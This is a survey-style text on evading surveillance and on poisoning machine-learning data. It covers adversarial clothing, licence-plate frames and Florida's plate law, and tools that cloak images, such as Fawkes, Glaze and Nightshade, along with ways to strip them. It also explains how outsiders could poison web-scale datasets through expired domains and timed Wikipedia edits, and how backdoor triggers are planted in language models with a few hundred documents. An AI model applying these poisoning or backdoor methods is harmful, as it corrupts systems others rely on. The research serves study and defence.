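The disguises gave much less protection against the newer models. Recognition of white participants in the lined snood rose from 18% to 76%, and the snood with crosses became almost useless. The most successful model, QMagFace, accounts for image quality when it compares faces and was designed for difficult angles and lighting. The halo hat still prevented recognition of more than half of the white participants, and the goggles still prevented recognition of most of the black participants.

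However, these models only had to choose among 39 people. When the researchers expanded the database to about 3,000 faces, QMagFace still recognised 95% of white participants without a disguise, down from 100%. But its accuracy on white participants in the lined snood fell from 62% to 20%, and on brown participants in goggles from 67% to 11%. (The 62% is lower than the 76% in the table because it comes from a single configuration.)

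The size of the database matters much more for a disguised face than for an undisguised one. If a disguise changes the numbers representing someone's face so much that any given stranger has a 0.1% chance of being a closer match than the person's own portrait, the right portrait is still the closest 96% of the time with 38 strangers in the database (0.999³⁸), but only about 5% of the time with 3,000. An undisguised face is so close to its own portrait that there is rarely a closer match even among 3,000 strangers.

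A larger database occasionally improved recognition. The software picks the person who matches the most frames, so if four frames match the right person and five match the same wrong person, it picks the wrong one. Adding strangers to the database can split those five matches among several people, leaving the right person with the most. This may be why recognition of black participants in the lined snood rose from none to one in eight.

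When a disguise causes a wrong match instead of no match, someone else can be blamed. One bearded man from India was the most common wrong match for white participants. The older models wrongly matched people to him about 55 times in the videos without disguises and about 950 times in the videos with disguises. There were ten times as many disguised videos, so the rate less than doubled, but it was already high for one person among 39. Petrelli and colleagues conclude that a human has to check every match and take responsibility for it. They had promised participants that the videos would stay on the researchers' own computers, so they used no commercial software, and the results may not apply to the systems that police forces buy.

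### Protection or protest

Companies now sell clothes that are supposed to confuse cameras. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called the idea cool but "mostly security theater". He argued that nobody should trust these clothes without serious testing, and that even a tested garment may stop working after a software update. His main worry was that people would rely on them by mistake.

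In the news report that prompted his post, a commentator named Bell agreed that the products were not "tried and tested", but called fashion "a visible sign of resistance" even when the designs don't work perfectly. Some makers say much the same. The founder of the Italian label Cap_able told The New York Sun, in *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology*, that its garments can't protect people forever but will still be beautiful and have a deep meaning. According to Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, NtechLab said its system worked in spite of Cap_able's patterns, though as a face recognition company it has an obvious interest in saying so.

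The few hands-on tests give mixed results. In the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*, several garments easily evaded the detection built into one make of camera, but not software that estimates the position of a person's limbs. In *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (September 2026), the journalist Jason Koebler described trying a shirt by the German artist Simon Weckert. A green box marked "PERSON" vanished from a screen each time Koebler held the shirt in front of him, and returned when he took it away. Weckert made the shirt in response to new police cameras outside Kottbusser Tor, a busy underground station in Berlin. Those cameras can flag behaviour such as lying on the ground. Koebler's demonstration used a different camera, and he held the shirt up flat, which avoids the creases that made the T-shirt of 2019 less effective.

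Schneier and Bell disagree less than it seems, since both say the products lack proper tests. A loud shirt succeeds as protest if other people notice it, but it may put the wearer at greater risk by drawing the attention of police officers and anyone watching the footage. Unlike an artist with a demonstration screen, the wearer also can't tell when the shirt fails. Someone at serious risk has good reason to follow Schneier's advice, whatever the shirt's value as protest.

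Harvey has also answered academics who call such projects too individualistic. He argues that experiments by individuals can lead to collective action, and that a strong response to mass surveillance needs both legal and technical tools.

### False plates, noisy plates and patterned frames

Number-plate readers are structured like face-recognition systems. A detector finds the plate, and a second network reads the characters. The system stores the result with the time and place, and can check the plate against a list of wanted vehicles. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, has more than 100,000 cameras, according to Blaze Media (2026).

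In 2019 the American designer Kate Rose began selling clothes covered in pictures of false number plates, some of which spell out the Fourth Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that limits searches. A number-plate reader that mistakes them for real plates stores junk records. These make the database worse but, unlike data poisoning, leave the network's weights unchanged. If a camera records 10,000 cars a day and each shirt shows eight plates, people in such shirts would have to walk past 1,250 times a day to make half the records false, and the true records would still be there. An operator could also delete the records of any plate that doesn't belong to a registered car. Rose told Digital Trends (2019) that the shirts "may not work in a couple of years".

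Other projects try to stop a camera from reading a real plate. In 2025 the American musician and YouTuber Benn Jordan made faint noise patterns to put on the plate. The Decoder's *YouTuber draws attention to AI-powered mass vehicle surveillance in the U.S* reports that people could still read the plate, while software either misread it or failed to find it. It identifies the software as YOLOv8, a general object detector, and OpenALPR, a plate reader. Jordan suggested that putting a pattern on the plate holder instead might also work.

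Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026), in *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, tested that idea on a real car. Their pattern surrounded the plate without covering any of it and cost less than $100 to make. They photographed the car from a grid of distances and angles in four kinds of light, then ran the pictures through fast-alpr, an open-source plate reader whose weights they had used to design the pattern. The pattern reduced the number of correct readings by 49% overall and by 60% in full sunlight. As with the T-shirt, the reduction was larger, at 72.5%, when they added the pattern to the pictures digitally.

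At night with a camera flash, the pattern raised correct readings by 35%, because number plates reflect light back towards its source and stood out brightly against the printed border. Kalidasu and Ganapathy had designed the pattern to make the detector draw too large a box, but they think it helped the detector to locate plates that it otherwise missed. This is a serious weakness, because many roadside cameras use infrared flashes at night. The researchers mention infrared cameras as future work.

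Halving the number of correct readings also doesn't hide a car that passes several cameras. If a camera normally reads 90% of plates and the frame reduces this to 45%, a car that passes five cameras still has a 95% chance of at least one correct reading, assuming the readings are independent. The researchers designed the white-box attack for one plate on one vehicle and don't claim that it would work on other readers.

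A second version of the frame was designed to make the plate reader return a chosen false number that differed from the real one by two characters, and it did so in 13.8% of pictures. This could harm whoever owns that number. The Institute for Justice's *Dozens of Innocent Motorists Have Been Pulled Over, Detained at Gunpoint* (2026) describes an accidental error of this kind in Sherwood, Arkansas. A Flock camera misread an SUV's plate in February 2026, and police held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back.

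The most dramatic figure comes from Max Harari's Scarecrow project, which also prints a pattern on a frame. Blaze Media reports that the frame lowered a detector's confidence that a plate was present from 0.84 to 0.00. Harari allowed for changes in angle, brightness, blur and distance, but said he had not tried the frame on a Flock camera. The two attacks that were tested both on a computer and in the physical world did worse in the physical world, so the 0.00 is weak evidence of how the frame would perform on a road.

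According to the security company Bitdefender, the American security researcher Bill Swearingen covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris in a printed pattern and drove it past a live Flock camera in 2026. The camera recorded the car, but its detection software logged nothing. A program had found the pattern in 31 million attempts, changing the design each time a detector still recognised it. Swearingen's system has also been tested on 11 open-source detectors. The uncovered wheels remained a problem. The drive-past test is better evidence than a simulation, but a single demonstration doesn't establish a failure rate, and the car is still very conspicuous in the footage.

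Hiding only the plate may not prevent tracking. Schneier (2026) noted in *Flock Cameras Can Surveil Cars Without License Plates* that Flock's system can also follow a vehicle by other features. The Decoder lists vehicle type, bumper stickers and damage among them. An unusual plate frame could become another.

### The law and the cameras themselves

Kalidasu and Ganapathy argue that their frame is legal in Texas, where courts have objected to frames that cover part of the text. The same frame would probably be illegal in Florida. Since 1 October 2025, state law has banned putting any material "onto or around any license plate" if it interferes with the plate's legibility or "detectability", or with the ability to record it (section 320.061, *Unlawful to alter motor vehicle registration certificates, license plates*, Florida Senate, 2025). The ban can apply even if a human can still read the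 plate.

Breaking this rule used to be a non-criminal traffic offence. The Florida Legislature's *CS/CS/HB 253* (2025) made it a second-degree misdemeanour for anyone who does it knowingly, which can mean up to 60 days in jail, as the City of Weston warns its residents. The same act created section 320.262, *License plate obscuring device prohibited; penalties* (2025), which covers devices made to be installed on a vehicle for the purpose of hiding a plate or interfering with its recording:

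| Act | Offence under section 320.262 |
|---|---|
| Buying or possessing such a device | Second-degree misdemeanour |
| Making, selling or distributing one | First-degree misdemeanour |
| Using one to help commit a crime or escape arrest for it | Third-degree felony |

Rose's clothes appear to fall outside both sections, because nobody attaches them to a vehicle. It is less clear whether the sections cover ordinary plate frames. In December 2025 Dave Kerner, the head of the state's highway safety department, sent police forces extra guidance on frames in *Obscured License Plates* (2025). *Navigating Florida's License Plate Visibility Statutes* (2025) reports that the state's courts have considered frames several times under an older statute without settling what counts as an illegal obstruction.

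*Florida Criminalizes License Plate Obscuring, Expanding the State's Surveillance Grid* (2025), an article by Ban the Cams, which campaigns against number-plate cameras, argues that the real purpose of Florida's law against obscuring plates is to keep surveillance data clean. Officials say the purpose is road safety. The two purposes are hard to separate, because a frame that hides a car from a commercial database also hides it from police looking for a driver who has fled a crash.

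Opponents have also targeted the cameras themselves. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes Brady O'Rourke of Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy road a few times a week and blocks a camera's view with a yellow sign on a long pole. Others have damaged cameras. Some city governments have voted to stop using them. Santa Cruz, California, decided in January 2026 to end its contract with Flock, and nearby Mountain View switched off its cameras the following month, which protects every passing driver regardless of the software the cameras ran.

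## Artists' and users' tools for altering images before upload, 2020–2026

Cloaking means altering one's own images before publishing them, so that models trained on them learn something false. People first used it to protect their faces, because companies collect photographs from the web to build face recognition systems. A disguise may fool a camera in the street, but it does not affect those photographs. People later used cloaking to protect artistic styles. It is a form of clean-label poisoning, because the images still show what their captions say.

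### Separating a face from its photographs

The best-known tool for faces is Fawkes, which a group at the University of Chicago released in July 2020. By April 2021, people had downloaded it more than 500,000 times. The method in *Fawkes* (2020) picks another person whose features are very different from the user's, then searches for small pixel changes that move the user's photograph towards that person in a network's feature space. The search resembles feature collision, but the user applies it to all of their own photographs. A recogniser trained on the altered photographs learns to connect the user's name with features that their real face doesn't have.

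Suppose a recogniser uses only two features. Anna's real face has the values (2, 3), and her cloaked photographs have the values (8, 7). When a street camera photographs her, the system looks for the closest face in its database. Her cloaked photographs are 7.2 away, but a photograph of Ben at (4, 3) is 2 away, so the system identifies her as Ben. If a friend has posted one ordinary photograph of Anna, with the values (2.5, 3), that photograph is 0.5 away and the system identifies her correctly.

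In the developers' tests, Fawkes prevented recognition in 95% to 100% of cases. The rate fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's photographs had not been altered, or "cloaked", by the tool. The developers warned that later methods might defeat the cloaks.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, argued that this last problem has no solution. Once a company has copied a cloaked photograph, the user can't update the cloak, but the company can try each new recogniser on it. Faces change so slowly that a picture taken at 20 can still identify someone at 30, so the cloak fails if even one later recogniser resists it.

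"Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition" tested two versions of Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. Each run cloaked all of one celebrity's online photographs, and the results were averaged over 20 celebrities. An older recogniser misidentified people 8% of the time when their online photographs were unprotected and 55% to 77% of the time when they were cloaked. The researchers then ran the public tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained the recogniser to give each person's cloaked and ordinary pictures similar features. After that, it made no more errors on people who used a cloak than on anyone else. A separate classifier detected cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall.

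A company could also defeat these tools by waiting for newer recognisers. The first version of Fawkes worked only against the recogniser it was designed to fool. The April 2021 version worked perfectly against a newer recogniser and fooled several others, but failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey fooled MagFace but not a recogniser that Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built from CLIP. Updating the tool didn't restore protection for users with older photographs online. When half of someone's pictures had the first Fawkes cloak and half had the second, the recogniser that the second version targeted had an error rate of only 6%.

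The CLIP recogniser was still vulnerable to attacks designed for it, so a new version of LowKey could have fooled it. But a company could ignore the new photographs and keep using old ones, including those most people had posted before cloaking tools existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worried that cautious people would trust the tools and post photographs they would otherwise have kept private, and concluded that only legislation could protect them. Their tests used tidy, pre-aligned pictures and one cloaking user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice, but the argument that a company can keep using old photographs doesn't depend on those conditions.

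### Glaze and the imitation of style

Glaze and Nightshade, two later tools from the Chicago group, target image generators, which produce pictures from text prompts and, unlike classifiers, have no fixed list of categories. In a typical generator, an encoder turns each training picture into features, a second network learns which features go with which captions, and a decoder turns features back into a picture. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can download a public generator and train it further on about 20 of the artist's works, which takes under 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card.

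Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) found in *Glaze* that Fawkes, a tool for cloaking photos against face recognition, did not prevent image generators from imitating an artist's style, even when its changes were clearly visible. A face recogniser's features mainly describe identity, while a generator's must describe everything needed to redraw the picture, including objects, their positions and colours. A general cloak therefore uses most of its allowed alteration on features unrelated to style.

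Glaze avoids this by first using a generator to repaint the artwork in another style, such as that of Van Gogh, while keeping the content the same. Because the two versions differ mainly in style, moving the original towards the repainted version changes mainly its style features. If x is the artwork, x_T the repainted version, Φ the encoder and δ the change to the pixels, Glaze minimises

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖² + α × max(visible change − p, 0)

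The first term brings the features of the cloaked artwork close to those of the repainted one. The second is zero until the visible change exceeds the budget p, and then grows. A network trained to predict how different two pictures look to people scores the visible change. The artist publishes the cloaked artwork, not the repainted version.

Glaze's developers surveyed more than 1,100 members of the art community. Participants compared an artist's real work with a generator's imitations and rated how well Glaze had prevented imitation. At a cloak strength of p = 0.05, they rated it successful about 93% of the time, compared with under 5% when the generator had trained on unprotected art. More than 92% of the artists were willing to post work with cloaks of that strength. When only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked, the success rate was still 87%.

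A partly effective cloak can still help protect against style imitation. A face recogniser outputs a single name, so a weakened cloak may not change the result. An image generator's output varies continuously, so even a small shift in features mixes some of the wrong style into the picture. Ugly imitations also counted as successful protection in the ratings. For example, adding noise to the cloaked art before training weakened the cloak but also trained the generator to produce noisy pictures.

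### Nightshade and the meaning of a word

Glaze protects one artist's style when somebody trains a generator on that artist's work. Nightshade is meant to damage the generator itself, for everyone who uses it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, proposed it as a deterrent to companies that ignore requests not to collect images. To make a generator draw cats when asked for dogs, the program works as follows:

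1. Collect captioned photographs of dogs, find the 5,000 captions closest in meaning to "dog", and choose some at random.
2. Ask a public generator for "a photo of a cat" many times to get a set of typical cats.
3. Alter the dog photograph that belongs to each chosen caption until its features resemble those of one of the cats, using the Glaze formula with the cat in place of the repainted artwork.

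People see a correctly captioned dog, but a generator trained on the picture learns to connect the word "dog" with the features of a cat. As with clean-label attacks on classifiers, the effect often transfers to other models. Poisoned images made with one generator succeeded at least 72% of the time on three others.

Poisoning a word takes few images because even a huge dataset contains relatively few pictures for each word. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned images, about 0.1% of captions contain "dog", and more than 92% of nouns appear in fewer than 0.04%. Clean pictures of dogs also vary widely, so their effects on the weights partly cancel, whereas the poisoned pictures all shift the weights in the same direction. One test had an average of 2,260 clean images related to each word. If their effects were equally strong and had random directions, they would typically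 add up to only about √2,260, or 48, times the effect of one image, and 48 poisoned images could match that. The effects of real dog pictures must be more consistent than this, since generators do learn to draw dogs.

Shan and colleagues trained one generator from scratch on a million images and updated three existing ones with 100,000 new images each. They attacked 121 words for objects and styles, one at a time, and used CLIP to check whether the generated pictures still showed what the prompt named. The attack succeeded 70% to 80% of the time with 50 poisoned images and more than 84% of the time with 200. The simpler method of putting dog captions on cat pictures needed 500 to 1,000 images for a similar effect, and a filter that compares captions with pictures caught most of those.

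The damage spreads to related words, so a user can't avoid it by asking for a "puppy" instead of a "dog". The table shows how often Stable Diffusion XL, one of the updated generators, drew the wrong thing. The distance is how far each word is from the poisoned word in the generator's text features.

| Distance from the poisoned word | Average number of words | Failures with 100 poisoned images | Failures with 300 poisoned images |
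|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the word itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

Unpoisoned generators also failed up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no measurable damage. But when the researchers poisoned 250 words with 100 images each, pictures of things they had not targeted also became noticeably worse. If the update included the usual 100,000 clean images, the 25,000 poisoned ones made up a fifth of the training data.

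The figure of 100 images per word also depends on the size of the training set. A random update of 100,000 images would contain only about 100 with "dog" in the caption. In the generator trained from scratch, the number of poisoned images needed was about 2% of the number of clean images related to the word. All 600 million LAION-Aesthetic images would include about 600,000 with "dog" in the caption. If the 2% still applied at that scale, which was not tested in the study, an attacker would need at least 12,000 poisoned images, and more once related pictures, such as those of puppies and wolves, were counted.

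The researchers tried several defences. Discarding images with unusually high training loss caught 47% of the poisoned images, as did discarding images whose captions seemed not to match, but both barely reduced the attack's success. Replacing every caption with one written by a captioning program didn't help much either, because the program usually recognised the dog and described it.

### Removing the changes

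In 2024 Robert Hönig and colleagues had more success by cleaning the images, testing simple processing methods against Glaze and two similar tools. Their most effective method, noisy upscaling, adds random noise to a cloaked picture and passes it through a public program that enlarges images and removes noise. The added noise masks much of the cloak, and the program fills in plausible detail. Human raters compared two imitations of an artist, one from a generator trained on the cleaned pictures and one from a generator trained on art that had never been cloaked. They preferred the first in a median of more than 40% of comparisons for each tool, where about 50% would be expected if cleaning removed the protection completely.

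In 2023, Shan and colleagues had also tried adding noise and then removing it, and reported that Glaze still succeeded more than 85% of the time. But they trained the generator on the noisy art and removed the noise from its imitations afterwards. Noisy upscaling removes the noise from the art before training, so the generator doesn't learn to reproduce it.

LightShed, which Hanna Foerster and colleagues published in 2025, removes the changes that protection tools such as Nightshade make to images. Anyone can run these tools on their own pictures, so the researchers could train a network on pairs of images with and without protection. The network learns to output only the pattern that a tool has added. If the output contains enough structure, LightShed treats the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. It detected Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy.

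The changes that Glaze and Nightshade make to images are regular enough for a detector to learn. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) split images into waves of different widths and directions, a standard way to find regular patterns. The changes were concentrated along the directions that were already strongest in the picture, whereas random noise would have spread its energy over all the waves. This may help to hide the changes from people, but it leaves a consistent trace for a detector. Applying both tools to the same picture made the trace easier to detect. Martin and colleagues also note that noisy upscaling works best on flat, smoothly shaded art, because heavy texture hides the changes better.

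A company could instead replace the generator's encoder to avoid cleaning billions of images. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) adversarially trained the encoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used public generator. They used 100,000 images, with changes of up to 8/255 chosen to make the encoder and decoder reproduce each picture badly. Another term in the loss kept the features of ordinary images close to their old values so that the rest of the generator still worked.

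With the new encoder, a generator trained on 10,000 images resisted Nightshade even when the changes were as large as 15/255 and clearly visible. The evidence on Glaze is weaker, and it remains unclear whether the encoder works against it. Lee and colleagues asked a generator to edit 100 photographs, with and without Glaze, and measured how similar the two results were. The new encoder raised the similarity from 0.84 to 0.91, where 1 means identical. They did not test the imitation of an artist's style, which Glaze is meant to prevent. The Glaze developers had tried a similar encoder in 2023 and reported that it didn't defeat their tool.

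When the developers released Glaze in March 2023, they told users that future attacks might defeat it and described it as protection for the period before courts and lawmakers act. In 2024 they released an updated version in response to noisy upscaling, but as with Fawkes, an update can't protect pictures that somebody has already copied.

Shan and colleagues, who made Nightshade, argue that if a company detects poisoned images and discards them, the artist has succeeded in keeping the work out of the training data. This argument works against filtering, but not against LightShed or a new encoder, which let the company train on the pictures anyway. Cleaning images still takes time and computing power, so protective tools may discourage some people even when they don't stop a determined one.

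### What one artist can change

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) tested how much leaving an artist's work out of the training data would change a generated picture. They generated a picture, removed one image, person or artist from the data, and generated the picture again from the same random starting point. They repeated this for every possible removal and recorded the largest change.

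Removing each of 744 artists in the ordinary way would mean training 744 more generators. Dai and Gifford instead built each generator from several smaller ones and averaged their outputs. With four small generators, for example, six artists can each be assigned to a different pair. To remove one artist, they switch off the pair trained on that artist's work, which leaves at least one generator trained on the work of every other artist. The number of small generators needed grows slowly with the number of artists, and 12 would be enough for up to 924.

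The researchers built 24 of these combined generators, with training sets of between 256 and 162,770 images. The larger the training set, the less difference any single removal made. A generator trained on 1,336 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was a 15th-century painting attributed to Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing all of Campin's work changed the picture considerably. A generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced one whose closest match was a landscape by Thomas Jones, and removing all of Jones's work hardly changed it. The researchers found the same trend when they retrained ordinary generators from scratch on small sets of handwritten digits, so the averaging method did not cause it.

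Dai and Gifford suspect that large datasets contain the same information many times over. In Yavuz (2026), *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai describes a hypothetical company that removes David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash* from its data. Parodies and other images that echo the painting might remain, and a generator could still produce something similar. "The more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is," Dai said. This could make it harder for artists to show that a company's use of their work affected a particular picture.

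Some reports went further than the study. Wright (2026), in *Artists Want to Prove Their Work Was Stolen by AI*, wrote that the output would stay the same even if it looked exactly like an artist's work. According to the study, commercial generators produce near-copies of training images at a rate of roughly one in a million, and these may well be traceable. The study also leaves open whether an output can be attributed to larger groups of images. It tested only two of the 24 generators by removing artists' work, and its experiments with text prompts used photographs of celebrities. A request for a picture in the style of a named artist could depend much more on that artist's work.

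Dai and Gifford measured only the effect of removing data, so their finding doesn't imply that one artist's poison would be harmless. If an artist withdraws 100 pictures of dogs, the generator can still learn what dogs look like from thousands of similar pictures. Publishing 100 Nightshade pictures instead adds false information that the other pictures don't contain, and all 100 push the generator in the same direction.

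An artist's poisoned images have more effect when fewer other pictures share their caption words. In a large training run, poisoning "dog" would probably take thousands of images from many people. An artist's name appears in far fewer captions, and the artist may have made most of the pictures captioned with it. Cloaking those pictures could strongly affect imitations that use the name, if nobody removes the cloaking before training and few uncloaked copies are already in circulation.

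## Poisoning data collected from the web, 2023–2026

An artist who publishes a poisoned picture can only hope that a company collects it. Most academic studies of poisoning assumed instead that the attacker could already edit the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways an outsider could do this. Both exploit the delay between someone choosing a web page for a dataset and someone else downloading it.

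### Expired domains and timed edits

LAION-400M, a public dataset from 2021, lists 408 million web addresses of pictures, with a caption for each. It doesn't include the pictures themselves, which people who compile such lists usually avoid distributing because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years later. Website owners sometimes stop paying for their domain names, and whoever buys a lapsed domain can put different pictures at the old addresses, which keep their original captions in the list.

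An attacker who bought the expired domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. The opportunity grows as a dataset ages, because more of its domains expire. About 0.7% of LAION-400M's images were on expired domains, compared with 6.5% for PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010. New datasets are vulnerable too, because domains can expire while the images are still being collected. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out in 2022, an attacker with $1,000 could have bought domains holding 0.1% of its images.

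To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, but they answered every request for a picture with an error message. They tested the effect of poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures (0.00025% of the total) and training a CLIP model on the result. The model gave a chosen photograph the attacker's label in 60% of cases.

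The second method targets Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models. Wikipedia asks them not to crawl the live site and publishes a complete copy twice a month. A program makes this copy by going through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an attacker can predict to within about half an hour when it will reach a particular article. Volunteers often undo vandalism within minutes, but if the program has already copied the page, the vandalism stays in that copy. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in other languages. They did not test this by editing Wikipedia, and they concede that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to alter so many articles.

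Nobody seems to have been using either method. The researchers looked for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in a dataset of 3.3 million images, and its new owner was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M.

The remedy for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a file and changes if the file does. The dataset's makers publish a hash for each picture, and the downloading program discards pictures that don't match. Six of the datasets adopted this after Carlini and colleagues contacted their makers, and the most popular downloading program added an option to check the hashes. However, strict checking also rejects pictures that have only been resized or recompressed, because this changes their hashes. In the dataset of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 but only 1.1 million matched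 their original hashes, so strict checking would discard the other 1.8 million.

For Wikipedia, the researchers suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day and applying volunteers' corrections before release. They estimated that volunteers undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Neither remedy works for a general crawl of the web, where there is no trusted original for comparison and nobody checks the changes.

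### 250 documents

Researchers had usually measured the poison in a language model's training data as a percentage, which made large models look safer because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, and their training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each model trained on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, except that some models of the two smaller sizes trained on half or twice as many. The researchers trained every combination three times.

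Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens that a model is choosing between, so it is very high for gibberish.

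With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. With 100, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 420,000 tokens, a share that shrinks as the models grow:

| Weights in the model | Training tokens at 20 per weight | Share of tokens in 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
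| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest and were just as easy to poison. Souly and colleagues point out that larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text. Another likely reason is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so they provide no competing evidence about what should follow it. Nightshade's poisoned images do compete with unpoisoned images captioned with the same word, so the attack needs more poisoned images as the dataset grows.

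The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack succeeded when the researchers trained existing models further. In one series of experiments, they taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German after a trigger. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate of 80%, whether the training set had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

The figure of 250 documents is limited evidence about the safety of finished products. Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant and easy to notice, and Souly and colleagues left open whether a more complicated behaviour would need more documents. They also did not give the 72 models the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, though they did try further training on models with the German trigger. Training on clean text alone weakened the trigger slowly. When they also trained an open model, Pythia,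 to answer German questions in English, the trigger almost stopped working. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened it.

In September 2026 a different group found that planting a different kind of behaviour also depended on the number of poisoned examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden action in a 4-billion-weight model that operates other software. They varied the number of poisoned and clean examples separately across 161 training runs. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and became common from about 1,000. Adding clean examples did not prevent it. The number needed therefore depends on the behaviour and the method of training, and is not always 250. Near the threshold, Pallakonda and colleagues found that it also depended on chance.

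### Damage without a trigger

Somebody who wants to make a model worse at everything has a different problem, because every clean document then counts against the poison. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with about 135 million to 1.3 billion weights on web text mixed with either random characters or passages that switched into French. They then measured perplexity on clean text and compared it with that of an identical model trained without poison. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

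increase ≈ C × rᵃ

where r is the poisoned share of the training tokens. The exponent a was not a whole number, and both a and C changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

This is odd, because a simple argument predicts that a should be 2. Suppose a model has one weight, w. Clean data gives a loss of w², which is lowest at w = 0, and poison gives a loss of (w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

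(1 − r) × w² + r × (w − 1)²

and the minimum is at w = r. The poison has moved the weight by an amount proportional to its share. But the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so this small move raises it only by r². Doubling the share quadruples the damage, and cutting the share to a hundredth cuts the damage to a ten-thousandth. Halder and colleagues proved that the same holds for any number of weights if the losses are smooth and the clean loss has a proper minimum, curving upwards in every direction.

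They explain other exponents using heavy-tailed data, in which a few extreme examples carry much of the information. A learner can limit the influence of any single example to a cap k. Lowering the cap reduces the harm each poisoned example can do, but discards more of the information in rare clean examples. In a simple case, the error from the lost information is 1/k and the error from the poison is r × k. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at k = 1/√r. If r is 1%, the cap is 10 and each error is 0.1. If r is 0.01%, the cap is 100 and each error is 0.01. The loss rises with the square of the error, so cutting the poisoned share a hundredfold now reduces the damage a hundredfold, and the exponent is 1 instead of 2.

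The exponent depends on the tail. The mathematics is exact only for a simplified model. Its link to language models is a hypothesis, which treats stopping training after a limited time as the cap. The experiments also used larger shares of poison than studies of triggers do, and Halder and colleagues say very small shares need further work.

These studies suggest that planting a trigger takes a fixed number of documents, regardless of the size of the dataset, while general sabotage takes a fixed share of the data. This is an inference from separate experiments, none of which tested both kinds of damage on the same large model. If it is right, the 250 documents that were enough to plant a trigger would do very little general damage. They made up 0.00016% of the data, so even if damage fell only in proportion to the share, they would do 1/6,250 of the damage of a 1% share.

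### When clean data strengthens the poison

The number of poisoned examples is not always enough to predict what a trigger will do, because their effect can depend on the clean examples around them. Clean data made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which the poison did almost nothing until they added clean data.

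Their simplest case is a classifier of handwritten digits. The researchers first trained it normally, then trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 that had a white patch in one corner and the label "7", along with correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. They then tested whether the patch would also make the classifier label a 5, 6, 8 or 9 as "7", and it did so only 9.8% of the time. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the figure rose to 60.5%. When they instead added 9,000 more images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, it fell to 6.2%.

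In the original mixture, every image of a 0 to 4 had both the patch and the label "7". The classifier could fit these labels by connecting "7" with the patch, with the shapes of the digits, or with both. In the clean images, the same shapes appeared without the patch and had other labels, which left the patch as the only consistent explanation.

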